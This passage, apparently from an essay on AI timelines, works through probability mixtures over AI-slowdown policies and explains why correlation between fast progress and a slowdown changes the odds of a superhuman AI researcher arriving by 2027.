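|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Half speed | 30% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Three-year stop | 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Mixture** | | 45% | 66% | 84% |

The chance by the end of 2027 falls from 60% to 45%, below even odds, but the median moves only about five months, from October 2027 to March 2028. If the three policies have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the mixture gives 30%, 48% and 77%, with a median in early 2029.

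This calculation assumes that the speed of AI progress has no effect on policy, but alarming progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that, without intervention, progress is fast enough to produce the researcher in 2027. Companies or governments slow development before it arrives in half of those futures, and in a tenth of the others. The probability that the researcher arrives in 2027 is then 30%.

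A forecaster who ignores the connection multiplies the 66% chance of no slowdown (30% from the fast futures and 36% from the slow ones) by the 60% forecast and gets 40%, which is too high. The 60% is the chance of arrival if nobody slowed AI down, but the mixture needs the chance of arrival among the futures where nobody does. Those futures include a larger share of slow progress, so that chance is 30% out of 66%, or 45%.

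The AI Futures Project's dates are forecasts of what would happen without intervention, which is useful for someone deciding whether to intervene. They can't go directly into the mixture unless policy is unrelated to progress. They are also hard to score, because if governments or companies slow AI development substantially in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher arrives, the result won't show whether the forecast was right.
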